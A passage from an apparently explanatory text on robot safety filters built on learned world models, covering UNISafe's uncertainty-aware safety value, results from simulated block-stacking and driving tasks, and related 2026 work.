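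Noise in the recordings prevents this in two ways. With σ = 0.01, the ideal uncertainty for the push of +0.14 is 0.053, so a planner with a threshold of 0.01 rejects the push as too uncertain. With σ = 0.1, the uncertainty is only 0.006, which is below the threshold, but the model now predicts a tilt close to 0.26, and the planner rejects the push because of that tilt.

### Safety filters that look further ahead

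A safety filter checks another policy's actions and replaces those that would lead to danger. If it checks only the next prediction, it may act too late. With σ = 0.01 and a threshold of 0.01, once the broom's tilt exceeds 0.24, predictions are too uncertain for every possible push, including the expert's, so the filter has to act before the tilt gets that large.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, do this by treating uncertain predictions as failures. Their filter, UNISafe, first gives each state a margin, which is negative if the state is a known failure or the prediction leading to it was too uncertain. It then calculates a safety value V. Leaving out a discount factor,

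V(state) = min{margin of this state, max over actions of V(next state)}

V is the smallest margin on the best available path. It is negative if every path leads to a failure or an uncertain prediction, even several steps later. If the proposed action leads to a state where V is near or below zero, the robot takes the action with the highest V instead.

Training and checking happen inside a world model that compresses camera images into an internal state. Setting the threshold by conformal prediction on held-out recordings again limits only false alarms.

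Seo and colleagues tested filters in a simulated task where a robot arm must pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives percentages over 1,000 starting situations.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Known failures only | 68 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| UNISafe | 72 | 20 | 8 | 38 |
| UNISafe with plain ensemble variance | 54 | 18 | 28 | 51 |

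UNISafe halved the failure rate but replaced more than a third of the actions. It normally compares the predictors' whole predicted distributions, so a small difference between their means counts for less where the outcome is very random. The version in the last row uses the variance between the means instead. It had slightly fewer failures but left far more runs unfinished.

A simpler test with a simulated car showed how sensitive the filter is to its threshold. The recordings contained 1,000 safe drives and none that entered the danger zone. At the calibrated threshold, the filter flagged 95 per cent of unsafe states. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced this to 43 per cent.

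The car example also shows why the estimate has to consider the action as well as the predicted state. In one case, the world model predicted that the car would enter an unrecorded danger zone and then jump somewhere safe. The jump was impossible, but the predicted state looked familiar. A familiarity measure based only on predicted states detected 56 per cent of unsafe states, while the same kind of measure applied to states and actions together detected 87 per cent.

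Seo and colleagues warn that predictions can also be biased in familiar situations, where the uncertainty is low. UNISafe's ensemble is separate from the world model and is trained to imitate its predictions, so it may not reflect the world model's own uncertainty. UNISafe also does not account for how bad an unlucky outcome could be. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) keeps UNISafe's treatment of uncertain predictions and adds a search for harmful but plausible disturbances.

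Other work tries to make the filters less restrictive. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares three ways to use examples of safe and unsafe states in training. Training a separate image encoder only on these examples led to the fewest rejected safe actions and the most goals reached. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses ensemble disagreement to define a set of states and actions where the model is accurate enough to train a filter.

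A filter can also respond to errors that the ensemble missed. In *When World Models Lie* (2026), the robot compares each predicted internal state with the one it infers from its next observation. The filter builds a set of possible states around later predictions, sized by recent errors, and uses the lowest safety value in the set. For the broom, this check would show that the model is false after one push, when the tilt is 0.26 instead of the predicted zero. The robot would then need a safe action from another source, such as a cloned policy, because planning with the false model would still lead it to push the wrong way.
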